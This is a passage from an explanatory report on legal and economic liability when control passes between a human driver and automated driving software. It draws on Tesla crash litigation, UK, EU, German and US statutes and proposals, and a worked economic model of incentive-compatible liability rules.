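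### The missing snapshot

In the Key Largo case, the claimants spent more than a year trying to get the snapshot. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, the car uploaded it straight after the crash, and Tesla's servers confirmed receiving it. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as was standard. A Tesla software manager later testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

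About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. The technician gave him some data but told him it was corrupted. The technician later said he had never switched on the computer holding the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

The claimants began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla said that it searched its servers using the identification numbers for the car's computer and the trip, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the claimants obtained the two computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who opened a copy of the computers' data and within minutes found the missing crash data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla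 then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

The claimants asked Judge Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the car as defective. Courts usually reserve such penalties for deliberate misconduct or bad faith. Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered the company to pay the cost of recovering it. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy".

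Both sides used the recovered data at trial. Smith told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden it, because it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. The claimants stressed that the car had given no warning that the road was ending. The augmented video also showed that the car's planned path ran through where the couple stood.

After the jury found Tesla partly responsible, the company argued that evidence about the missing data had been prejudicial and irrelevant (Fortune, 2025). Tesla has a point, since a bad search in 2023 does not make a car built in 2019 any more defective. But the jury also had to decide how far to trust Tesla's claims about its own technology, and the way Tesla handled the data was some evidence of its trustworthiness.

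### A recorder for each change of control

UN Regulation 157 requires a standard recorder that would prevent part of this dispute. The regulation sets approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems at Level 3, and applies in Europe and several other places but not in the United States. A car approved under it must have a "data storage system for automated driving", which logs:

1. each time the system switches on;
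2. each time it switches off, and whether the driver used the off switch, the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator;
3. each transition demand, and the reason for it; and
4. each emergency manoeuvre, serious failure and detected collision.

Each entry has a date and time. The recorder must still be readable through a standard connection after a severe crash, so an investigator should not have to rely on the manufacturer's servers. National law determines who may have the data.

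The recorder timestamps events only to the whole second. A car at 62 mph travels 28 m in that time, and the recorder could not show that a shutdown happened exactly half a second before impact. It must preserve the order of events within the same second, so an investigator could still tell that the system had switched off before the collision. The log also leaves out video and detected objects, so it can show that a driver took over after a transition demand, but not whether a pedestrian was in the road at the time. Because Autopilot is a Level 2 system, the regulation would not have required this recorder in McGee's car or Jeremy Banner's.

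### Who has to prove what

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive gives makers a strong reason to produce their records. It applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so most cars now on the road stay under the older rules. An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

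The court must presume that the product was defective if:

1. the maker fails to disclose the evidence it was required to disclose;
2. the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
3. the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If a case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

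Under these rules, the Key Largo claimants could have asked the court to presume a defect without proving that Tesla deliberately hid the snapshot. They would still have had to address causation. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the maker has, so it is less useful if the data no longer exists.

Britain puts more of the burden on the driver, at least in criminal cases. *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, protects a "user-in-charge" from prosecution for the way a self-driving car drives. To qualify, a person must have the self-driving feature engaged and be in a position to control the car, but not be controlling it. Because being engaged and being in control are separate questions, a driver who pressed the accelerator while the car was steering might lose the protection even though the feature was still on.

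Under section 51, a driver who claims this immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the alleged offence did not happen after the time limit on a transition demand had run out. In English criminal law, a defendant who has to prove something normally needs to show only that it is more likely than not.

The burden is lighter if the driver argues that the time limit had run out but the car then broke certain requirements of its authorisation. The driver need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

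It seems fair to ask drivers to prove that a machine was driving if they can easily get the log. Without it, a driver may have only their own word about when the feature was on and whether a demand to take over appeared. A truthful driver could then be convicted because the log was missing.

### When the maker holds the record

Any system that divides blame using vehicle data has a serious weakness, because the maker often has the fullest record of a crash, knows best how to read it and may have to pay if it shows a defect. The problem extends beyond the Key Largo snapshot. Bolado (2025) reported in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* that a Florida state judge had penalised Tesla in another lawsuit for repeatedly failing to produce testing documents, and then supplying them in a nearly useless format.

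Reports to the regulator only partly solve this. NHTSA publishes most of what makers submit, and a maker that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation. But makers may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. The last two are the most useful for judging a handover. Electrek has been trying to match Tesla's redacted reports with fatal crashes that the news had covered as ordinary accidents. It found that Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of the industry's reports on driver assistance, though it believes Tesla's systems also cover the most miles.

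*Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, argues for standard data on how and why collisions happen, and for recording near misses too. It describes a survey about a girl called Molly, who is hit by an empty self-driving car with no witnesses. Most people expected such a car to record the accident, although the rules at the time did not necessarily require it. They were more willing to say that cars should have recording equipment than to pay for it, which suggests that manufacturers may not provide it unless the law requires them to.

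A standard format would make the data easier to read, but investigators also need access to it. The hacker in the Key Largo case told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened its controls, and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. The car could send a copy to an independent body whenever it sends one to the maker, so that investigators would not have to rely on the maker's search. But many drivers would dislike owning a car that automatically sent evidence against them to the authorities.

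## What do statutes and model rules say about the moment of handover?

A car's log can show when a driver switched on automated driving, but few legislatures have set out the legal consequences of doing so. The closest provision is a sentence in the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, under which a person who carelessly lets a car start driving itself can lose any claim against its insurer. Most other provisions, in Britain and elsewhere, cover the takeover, when control returns to the person.

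### A careless handover in British law

The 2018 Act makes the insurer pay first. If an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a public road in Great Britain, its insurer is liable to anyone who suffers injury or damage, and the victim doesn't have to prove anybody was careless. The Crown and public bodies exempt from buying insurance pay as owners instead. The legal scholar Goudkamp explains in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that victims would otherwise have had to sue manufacturers, some of them based overseas, and that product liability claims in Britain are expensive and rarely succeed.

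The insurer must also pay the person in charge of the car. Ordinary third-party insurance does not do this, because a driver who causes a crash can't claim on it for his own injuries. Section 3(2) takes the benefit away again if:

1. the person in charge allowed the vehicle to begin driving itself when that was not appropriate;
2. it was negligent to do so; and
3. the accident was "wholly due" to that negligence.

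Only the person in charge loses compensation because of a foolish handover. A pedestrian whom the car hits still gets full compensation, and so does a passenger who had no part in the handover. Under section 5, the insurer can then claim the money back from anyone else who was liable to the victim, which in principle includes the person who handed over control. But Goudkamp points out that a single policy has to cover both the vehicle's own driving and that person's liability, so the insurer would gain little by suing its own customer. It would usually do better to pursue the maker.

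The exception in section 3(2) applies only if the accident was "wholly" due to the handover, which is a demanding test. Suppose a man switches the system on where side roads cross the highway, and the car drives into a truck. The insurer says he chose the wrong road. He can reply that the car should have refused to take over there, or that a decent system would have braked. If a court accepts either reply, the accident was only partly due to his handover and the exception does not apply. A self-driving car that accepts a handover outside its operating conditions has usually failed as well, so the exception fits best when the person knows something the car can't detect. For example, he might have heard on the radio that a bridge ahead had collapsed and switched the system on anyway.

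The negligence must also lie in the handover itself. If a driver speeds into a bend, sees a stationary car and turns on self-driving one second before hitting it, the speeding caused the crash, so section 3(2) does not apply. The insurer would have to argue either that the vehicle did not cause the accident while driving itself, in which case the insurer owes nothing under the Act, or that the amount it owes should be reduced.

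Section 3(1) provides for reductions. If the injured person caused the accident or the damage "to any extent", the court lowers the payment as it would for contributory negligence in an ordinary claim. For a personal injury worth £1,000,000, with percentages chosen only as illustrations, the insurer would pay:

| Injured person | How far the careless handover explains the accident | Insurer pays |
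|---|---|---|
| Careful pedestrian | Wholly | £1,000,000 |
| Careful passenger | Wholly | £1,000,000 |
| Person in charge | 40% | £600,000 |
| Person in charge | 90% | £100,000 |
| Person in charge | Wholly | Nothing |

There is no threshold like Florida's, so a person who is 51 per cent to blame still recovers 49 per cent.

### Comparing a person with nobody

To set the percentage by which damages are reduced, a court has to compare the injured person's fault with someone else's. The Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 applies only where the defendant was at fault, and the insurer has done nothing wrong. Section 6(3) of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 therefore treats the vehicle's behaviour as the fault of whoever has to pay.

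That makes a reduction possible but gives no way of calculating it. Section 3(1) sets the amount at whatever reduction would apply if the injured person had sued somebody other than the insurer or owner. Goudkamp objects that Parliament never identified this other person and seems not to have noticed that there might not be one. He tentatively suggests that it could be a hypothetical motorist who drove exactly as the car did. He calls the provisions an embarrassment because they are so complicated.

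The choice of comparison could matter a great deal just after a handover. If the car in the Delray Beach crash had been self-driving, a court might compare the person who handed over control with an imaginary motorist in the car's place. A motorist who had been at the wheel for ten seconds and drove into the side of a trailer at 69 mph without braking would look extremely careless, so the person would probably lose only a modest part of the damages. If the handover came two seconds before impact, the motorist would hardly have had time to react, and most of the blame would go back to the person. If the "other person" were the maker instead, the court would compare the person's press of a button with the maker's years of engineering decisions.

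Goudkamp offers two simpler solutions. Parliament could have left contributory negligence out of these claims, or it could have based the reduction only on how far the claimant fell short of reasonable care. The second option would suit handovers quite well, since the court could concentrate on what the person knew when pressing the button. But the reduction would be the same whether the car then drove well or terribly. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, accepted that the rules were complex but saw no urgent need to change them before courts had tested them in real cases.

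A more basic difficulty is deciding when the car starts "driving itself". Under section 8, it does so when nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. Goudkamp expects arguments about cars that are in the middle of passing control between human and car. Often these won't matter, because the same insurer pays whether the car or a careless human was driving. They matter if the victim can't prove that the human was careless, since the insurer can then avoid paying by showing that the human was driving. They also matter if the victim is the person in charge, such as a driver hurt a second or two after a handover, who has a claim if the car was driving and none if he was.

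### Immunity from prosecution

Section 47 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives an immunity from criminal liability to the user-in-charge, the person who could take control of a car that is driving itself. The immunity doesn't cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so they can still be prosecuted for being drunk or having no licence.

The immunity can continue after the automated driving ends. Suppose the car drifts onto the wrong side of the road, the person grabs the wheel, and a head-on collision follows half a second later. By then the person is an ordinary driver. Section 47(3) still protects them if the offence results from something the car did while they were the user-in-charge, unless the offence also results from their driving below the standard of a careful and competent driver after taking over.

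The sections in *Criminal liability for vehicle use* contain no matching rule for when a person creates a danger and then hands control to the machine. Suppose a woman takes a bend at 90 mph and presses the button to engage self-driving, and half a second later the car hits a cyclist. At the moment of impact she is the user-in-charge. Her lawyer could argue that she is immune because the car was driving. The prosecutor would answer that immunity depends on her status at the time of the act that makes up the offence, and that this act was her driving before she pressed the button.

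The prosecutor should win on a charge of dangerous driving, because she drove dangerously before the handover. A charge of causing death by dangerous driving is slightly more open to argument because the death came after the handover, though the driving that led to it was still hers. Parliament could have settled the point by adding a sentence, mirroring section 47(3), that kept drivers responsible for dangers they create before a handover.

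A new section 3C of the Road Traffic Act 1988 creates one offence that a court judges at the moment of handover. A user-in-charge is guilty if it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user, when the feature was engaged, that the vehicle's current state made it dangerous to use in that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, five if someone is seriously injured, and life if someone dies.

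The test in section 3C is a sensible way to judge a handover because it ignores anything that happens later. A driver commits the offence by setting off with bald tyres or a loose load, but not if a sound tyre bursts ten minutes into the journey. But "state" seems to mean the vehicle's condition, not its position on the road, so a driver who hands over control of a car in good condition while a truck is crossing in front of it has probably not broken section 3C.

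A driver also does not automatically lose the immunity by handing over in the wrong place. Section 48 removes it only if the feature is engaged outside its authorised locations and circumstances because the user-in-charge deliberately interfered with the car's equipment, or knew that somebody else had. A driver who was merely careless about the road appears to keep the immunity if the car accepted the handover. The same carelessness could reduce or defeat that driver's claim for injuries under the 2018 Act. This difference is defensible because losing compensation is less serious than going to prison, and a car that needs authorisation ought to be able to detect when it is on the wrong road.

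British drivers can't rely on much of this yet. The liability rules in the 2018 Act came into force on 21 April 2021, but Goudkamp found no court decisions on them and no car on sale that was advanced enough for them to apply. The government aims to bring the whole of the 2024 Act into effect in the second half of 2027. A person sitting in a car can't be a user-in-charge until ministers have authorised the car's self-driving feature.

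### Time to take control back

The 2024 Act is more detailed about takeovers. A transition demand must give the user-in-charge a set period in which to take control, and section 7 requires ministers to make rules that secure the following, as far as is reasonably practicable:

1. anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
2. the period is long enough to prepare for taking control and then to take it;
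3. the car continues to drive itself safely and legally in the meantime;
4. the car gives a further alert when the period ends; and
5. the car deals safely with the situation if nobody has taken over.

A person who ignores the demand loses the immunity when the period runs out, except for offences that result from the car's failure to meet the fifth requirement. A driver who sleeps through the demand is therefore not responsible if the car reacts to his failure to take over by swerving into a barrier.

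Parliament did not set the length of the period. Under UN Regulation 157, a car must normally wait at least ten seconds after a transition demand before it starts bringing itself to a stop. Germany's vehicle authority also uses ten seconds, according to Bergmann's lecture slides, *Ethical Challenges Concerning Liability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Under section 1a of the German Road Traffic Act, by contrast, a person who activates a highly automated driving function and uses it to control the car still counts as the driver. Section 1b lets that driver look away from the road, but he must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts him or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer exist. If it starts snowing heavily and the system isn't meant for snow, for example, he may have to act before the system prompts him.

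Whether the human or the AI was driving matters less to the victim than to the driver or manufacturer. Bergmann describes a German scheme in which the driver is liable for negligence, the manufacturer for a defective product and the owner under strict liability, with an insurer paying the compensation. Someone injured seconds after a handover can claim against the owner first, while the others dispute who was driving.

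All these rules give the person time to take over from the car, but they make the car responsible as soon as the feature engages. In most cases that seems fair, because a computer doesn't need time to stop doing something else and can check whether it is ready before it accepts control. Regulation 157 relies on such checks. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must be on a road closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

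But a check can't solve every late handover. If a driver presses the button two seconds before a collision, the car may refuse control after the driver has already let go of the wheel, or accept it too late to prevent the crash. The safest response would be for the car to brake whether or not it accepts control, but the law would still have to decide who was driving.

### A model statute that covers driver assistance

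Neither British Act covers driver assistance. An early consultation paper by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission focused on systems that need no human driver for at least part of a journey, and Parliament kept to that scope. In 2018 the government said that the first Act would not apply even to Level 3, although the Act's wording about monitoring could be read to include it. Jeremy Banner and George McGee were both supposed to watch the road, so neither Act would have covered their crashes.

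Goudkamp thinks the 2018 Act's line between self-driving cars and cars that need monitoring is in the wrong place for bystanders. He imagines a car that hits a pedestrian because its driver assistance malfunctions too suddenly for an attentive driver to react. She has no claim against the insurer under the Act, because the car needed monitoring, and none against the driver, who did nothing wrong. She would have to bring a product liability claim against the maker, which victims of self-driving cars can avoid under the Act.

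Two American academics have proposed rules that would close this gap. William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami and Philip Koopman is a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, replace the SAE levels with four modes of operation:

| Mode | How the car is driven | Who owes other road users reasonable care |
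|---|---|---|
| Testing | Software under trial steers while a trained test driver watches | Maker |
| Autonomous | Software steers and needs no help from a person | Maker |
| Supervisory | Software steers and a person helps to keep the car safe | Maker, until the duty returns to the person |
| Conventional | A person steers, perhaps with cruise control on | Person |

The "awkward middle" is supervisory mode, which combines Levels 2 and 3. A car enters it as soon as software steers on a sustained basis, whatever the manufacturer wrote in the manual. This removes the distinction between the two levels, which heavily shaped the arguments over Autopilot.

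The second part of the proposal is a legal fiction called the "computer driver". *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) would treat the computer driver as negligent whenever it took less care than an attentive and unimpaired human would in similar circumstances, and the maker would pay. If a car ran a red light and hit someone, the victim would only have to prove that it ran the light, as with a human driver, and would not have to prove a fault in the software. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) stresses that the standard is a reasonable driver, not an average one. A maker whose cars crash less often than people do would still have to pay for a crash that a reasonable driver would have avoided.

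The fiction also has a constitutional purpose. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles as equipment and the states regulate drivers. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) worry that if software counts only as equipment, questions of fault will shift from the states to the federal government. Calling the software a driver keeps those questions with the states.

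### When the duty changes hands

The computer driver takes on the duty of care immediately at the handover. It has that duty for as long as it is steering, according to Koopman's testimony to Congress, as reported in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*. The duty can return to the person if the computer asks them to take over or if they ignore warnings from the system that monitors attention. In either case, the person has ten seconds to regain control before the duty returns. Widen and Koopman's statute would prevent a court from finding the person at fault during the protected period, regardless of how the crash happened.

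Koopman's summary of the rules adds two conditions for shared driving. The maker must have an effective way to monitor the driver, and a person must intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know to do so.

The Delray Beach crash is a close test case because Banner turned on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before impact. Until then he was steering, so the car was in conventional mode and he had the duty of care, even with cruise control on. When he turned on Autosteer, the duty passed to the computer driver, and so to Tesla. If an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time, as the NTSB thought, the computer driver was negligent, even though the system worked as Tesla had designed it.

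The duty never returned to Banner, because the car neither warned him nor asked him to take over. Even if the car had warned him as soon as the force on the wheel disappeared, 7.7 seconds before impact, the ten-second allowance would have ended 2.3 seconds after he hit the trailer. For the same reason, the duty can't return by either route in any crash that comes less than ten seconds after the handover.

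Tesla would therefore have to rely on the duty to intervene, and the strength of that duty depends on what "know" means. If it means what Banner actually saw, he apparently didn't know about the truck, and he would benefit from not looking. If it means what he would have seen had he been watching, he was at fault, but then the ten-second allowance protects hardly anyone, since most dangers are visible to a person who is watching. Widen and Koopman connect the duty to the quality of the monitoring, so that a maker can't complain about inattention its own system allowed. That works well against a maker who lets drivers look away for minutes, but it is harder to apply to Banner, who let go of the wheel almost as soon as he had turned Autosteer on.

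The rules would also change the starting point in McGee's case by placing the duty on Tesla. The software was steering, so the car would have been in supervisory mode even though McGee's foot was on the accelerator. He might still have shared the blame for failing to intervene on a road he knew. The jury, applying ordinary Florida law, assigned him two-thirds of the blame.

If a person hands over control one second before an unavoidable collision, the computer driver has the duty of care at impact. It must match the conduct of an attentive human in similar circumstances, and no human given the wheel a second before impact could have avoided the collision. The computer driver is therefore not negligent, and the person answers for the driving that made the crash unavoidable. The human standard thus protects the maker from unfair blame, much as a grace period after the handover would. Its weakness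 is that a computer that could have braked in a tenth of a second, and saved someone from a worse injury, may escape blame because a person would have been slower.

The round figure of ten seconds will sometimes be wrong for the person as well. Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that drivers respond to simple dangers in a fraction of a second but may need tens of seconds in a complicated situation. A fixed period would excuse some drivers who had ample time and hold others responsible who had too little. Its advantage is that everyone can know in advance when responsibility changes, and no court has to estimate how long each driver needed.

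The rules for civil claims don't determine criminal liability. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, argue that existing law doesn't adequately establish who would be guilty if an automated car, without first signaling the person to take over, broke the speed limit by enough to make it a felony, or ran a red light and killed someone. Gless and Ligeti (2023), in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, found that the EU's measures on automated driving did not address criminal liability either.

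### American laws that name the driver

Some American legislatures have dealt with the question by declaring who the driver is. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019) is a model law that states can adopt for vehicles that monitor the road themselves. During automated operation, the driver is the "automated driving provider", a company that takes legal responsibility for the vehicle. A person who makes a completely automated trip doesn't need a licence, even in the driver's seat. The University of Alabama's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2022) warns that the company stops being the driver when the car enters a state without similar provisions. That state's general definition of a driver then applies, so the legal driver could change without anyone touching the controls.

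Mondaq's *Who's Liable When AI Takes the Wheel* describes a Tennessee law that treats the automated driving system, rather than a company, as the legal driver when deciding whether the vehicle's owner is liable. That helps an owner who was in the passenger seat, but the system has no money, so the victim still needs a company or an insurer to pay.

Rules of this kind work best in the middle of a long automated journey. Just after a handover they still identify the driver, but unless the statute separately covers dangers the person had already created, a court has to apply ordinary negligence law to what the person did before handing over control.

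No legislature had adopted a "reasonable computer driver" standard by May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's review, *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations*. Missouri was considering something similar that spring, in bills that would subject autonomous vehicles to claims for negligent operation as well as for defects. The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) opposed the bills as premature and argued that special liability rules were unnecessary for safety.

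Utah's *S.B. 292*, passed with an effective date of 6 May 2026, takes a different approach to product liability for automated driving systems. It gives makers a defence if their technology meets certain state-of-the-art standards, and it limits the kinds of claim people can bring against some of them. A similar idea helped Tesla in the Delray Beach appeal. Such a defence depends on what engineers could have built when they made the car, so the moment of handover may hardly matter.

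Many state laws draw the same line as the British Acts. Koopman notes that they regulate Levels 3 to 5 but not Level 2. Pressing the same button in two cars that drive equally well may therefore make a company the driver of one and leave the person as the driver of the other, depending on the level each maker claims.

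## Which rule gives both the driver and the maker a reason to take care?

Most of the law on handovers concerns who pays after a crash, but economists who study accidents ask how the prospect of paying changes what people do beforehand. Both last clear chance and a percentage split can fail that test, because a rule that makes the machine rescue careless drivers can also encourage drivers to be careless. To avoid this, the economist Donald Wittman proposed in 1981 keeping the second party liable for failing to act, while charging the first party for making the rescue necessary.

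### Relying on the second party

Economists usually judge a liability rule by the total cost of accidents, which is what everyone spends on precautions plus the expected loss from crashes (the chance of a crash multiplied by the harm it does). The law should therefore put pressure on whoever can prevent a crash at the lowest cost. When two parties act one after the other, which of them can do so at the lowest cost can change partway through.

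Wittman's example was the Canadian case *McKee v. Malenfant*, in which one driver carelessly left a truck standing on a highway and another drove into it. *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim* (Visscher, 2008) explains that the first driver could have prevented the crash most easily, but once the truck was there, the second driver should have avoided it. The court held the second driver liable because he had the last clear chance. After a car hit an unmarked combine harvester in the middle of the road, a Lithuanian court instead held the harvester's driver solely liable. The Canadian result gives drivers a stronger reason to avoid obstacles than not to leave them there, while the Lithuanian result does the reverse.

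Visscher modelled what happens when the law requires a stronger party, such as a motorist, to allow for a weaker party's mistakes. In his model, the weaker party takes as little care as the law allows, and the stronger party takes extra care to make up for it. The total cost is higher than if both had taken reasonable care. The model assumes that money can fully compensate the victim, which is untrue of a fatal crash, and few drivers would risk their lives for a damages award. But a driver who isn't thinking about damages can still relax because he expects the car to save him.

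Shavell (1982), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, found that liability rules lead both parties to behave well when the second party has a reason to act properly if, and only if, the first party did. This works as a threat, since a first party who knows that the second won't correct his mistake has to be careful himself. Shavell warned that the result might not hold in an extension of his model. The difficulty on the road is that some drivers will make the mistake anyway.

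### A worked example

Suppose a driver is about to switch on automatic steering on a road with side turnings. A crash would cost him 1,000. The chance of a crash is 10 per cent if neither the driver nor the machine takes care, and 1 per cent if either does. The driver can check that the road is suitable and keep watching it, which costs him 15 in effort and lost convenience. The machine can avoid the crash at a cost of 30, for better sensors and some unnecessary braking. The figures are invented and could be in any currency.

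| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected crash loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Driver only | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Machine only | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Both | 45 | 10 | 55 |

A good rule has to get the driver to take care, because the total cost is lowest when he alone does. It also has to make the machine step in if he hasn't, because spending 30 then cuts the expected loss by 90.

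In this example, the maker pays only if its machine could have avoided the crash and did not, and the driver bears the rest of his own loss. Under last clear chance, a maker whose machine did nothing about a careless driver would expect to pay 100. Avoiding the crash costs only 30, so the maker builds a machine that does. The careless driver then bears only the remaining risk of 10. Taking care would cost him 15 and leave him with the same risk, so he doesn't, and the total cost is 40 instead of the 25 it would be if he took care.

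Dividing the loss by percentage doesn't solve this. If courts put 40 per cent of the blame on the maker, it expects to pay 40 if it does nothing, which is still more than 30. So the machine steps in, the driver relaxes, and the total is 40 again. If courts put 20 per cent on the maker, it expects to pay only 20, so it does nothing. A careless driver would then bear 80, so he takes care, and the total falls to 25. This meets Shavell's condition, but the machine won't step in to stop a crash when a careful driver makes a mistake.

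The change comes at 30 per cent, where the maker's expected liability equals the cost of avoiding the crash. No percentage produces both a careful driver and a machine that rescues a careless one. Wittman made the same general criticism of comparative negligence, according to Visscher. A threshold like Florida's can have the same effect as the 20 per cent share, because a maker owes nothing to a driver who is mostly to blame for his own injury.

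The driver also has less reason to be careful when the machine is better at avoiding crashes. If the machine cut the chance of a crash only to 4 per cent, a careless driver would bear 40 and a careful one 25, so the driver would have a reason to watch the road under any of these rules. In this example, he relaxes only if the machine brings the chance below 2.5 per cent.

### A charge for the handover

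Wittman called his solution "marginal cost liability". A careless first party pays the extra cost of the second party's precautions, plus any loss that still occurs. If the second party doesn't take those precautions, it pays for the loss instead.

In the example, the driver would pay a charge of 30 for an unsuitable handover. Carelessness would then cost him 40, including the remaining risk, while care would cost him 25. The maker would still face a liability of 100 if the machine did not respond to the driver's mistake.

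| Rule | Careless driver bears | Careful driver bears | Machine rescues a careless driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last clear chance | 10 | 25 | Yes | 40 |
| Maker's share 40% | 10 | 25 | Yes | 40 |
| Maker's share 20% | 80 | 25 | No | 25 |
| Charge of 30, maker liable for inaction | 40 | 25 | Yes | 25 |

Any charge above 15 would make this driver careful, but a charge of 30, the burden his mistake puts on the maker, also gives the right incentive to a driver who finds care unusually difficult, at a cost of, say, 35. The total cost would be 45 if that second driver took care and 40 if he relied on the machine, so relying on it would be better. He would do so under a charge of 30, but a charge of 100 would push him into taking care that costs more than it saves.

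Courts can't easily collect the charge through damages, because it applies to every unsuitable handover and, if the machine steps in, only one in a hundred ends in a crash. To collect an average of 30 from each careless driver, a court would have to charge those who crashed 3,000, or three times the loss. Visscher therefore describes fines as the practical form of Wittman's idea, since the police can already fine drunk drivers who haven't hit anybody. If the authorities caught only one unsuitable handover in ten, the fine would need to be 300.

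Wittman's idea doesn't work if the second party has no time to respond, as in a handover one second before an unavoidable collision, or if the law can't punish the first party's mistake. For such cases Visscher suggests comparative negligence as second best, with the second party's share depending on how easily it could have responded. This gives makers a strong reason to deal with dangers that are easy to avoid. It would not solve the problem in the example, though, because a driver whose mistake the machine corrects still bears only 10.

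### Drivers who err anyway

The example assumes that drivers know the risk, and many probably don't. Suppose the driver thinks the chance of a crash is 1 per cent when it is really 10. Under the 20 per cent share, he expects carelessness to cost him 8, so he won't spend 15 on care, and the machine does nothing either. The total is then 100, the worst result, under a rule that had looked as good as any other.

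The choice of rule therefore depends partly on how many drivers would be careless whatever the law was. In this table, the other drivers respond to each rule as the example predicts:

| Drivers who are careless under any rule | Maker's share 20% | Maker's share 40%, or last clear chance | Charge of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| 10% | 32.5 | 40 | 26.5 |
| 20% | 40 | 40 | 28 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 40 | 32.5 |

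The smaller share beats the larger one only if fewer than one driver in five would err anyway. The charge does at least as well as either share in every row. It also works on an overconfident driver, as long as he expects to be caught, because he would then expect to pay 30 even if he thought a crash was impossible.

The figure of 15 may be wrong too. Visscher distinguishes people who choose to take too little care from people who find it very hard to take care. Small children can't judge traffic, and workers who repeat a task every day tend to become careless, so it makes sense for motorists and employers to allow for them. Supervising automatic steering is a lot like that repetitive work. If staying alert on a long drive cost 50, the total would be 60 with a watchful driver and 40 with a protective machine, so the machine should take care.

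Checking the road before handing control to the AI is much easier than watching the road for an hour afterwards. The economic case for holding drivers liable is therefore stronger for a bad handover than for attention that fades later in the journey.

### One design for millions of trips

In the example the machine responds to the driver's mistake, but long before the driver gets in, the maker has decided how it will respond. This changes the result for the 40 per cent share. Suppose the maker leaves out the ability to avoid the crash, and drivers know it. A driver would then bear 60 if he were careless, so he takes care, and the maker saves 30 and pays nothing. If drivers don't know, they rely on protection that isn't there and the total rises to 100. A maker can therefore gain by leaving out a safeguard and warning everyone about it, but the public gains only if drivers heed the warning.

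Software is also cheap to copy. Suppose it costs 3 million to develop reliable detection of crossing trucks. That is 30 per unsuitable handover if the maker's cars go through 100,000 of them, and 3 if they go through a million. In the second case, the total with a protective machine is 13, well below the 25 it costs for the driver to take care, so the maker should build the detection even if every driver could take care. A court looking at a single crash may not notice how cheap the maker's precaution was.

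### When courts get it wrong

Makers respond to what they expect courts to do. If claimants could prove the machine's failure in only one case in four, the maker's expected liability under last clear chance would fall from 100 to 25, and the maker would no longer have reason to spend 30 to avoid the crash. Similarly, if juries set the maker's share anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent, with an average of 25, a maker with many crashes would plan for the average and not spend the 30.

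Enforcement errors would also weaken the charge. If the authorities caught 80 per cent of careless handovers and wrongly charged 10 per cent of careful ones, carelessness would cost the driver 34 and care 28, so he would still be careful. If they caught only 40 per cent, carelessness would cost 22 and he would be careless. A charge of 30 works only if a careless driver's chance of paying it is more than 50 percentage points higher than a careful driver's. Vehicle data might make that possible, but a police officer at the roadside would probably struggle to tell the two apart that reliably.

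Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa argue in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that if either party could prevent an accident but neither knows what care costs the other, they can't predict which of them a court will blame. Care by one then reduces the risk of liability for both, so each relies too much on the other's care. This is roughly the position of a driver who doesn't know what his car can detect and a maker that doesn't know how closely the driver is watching.

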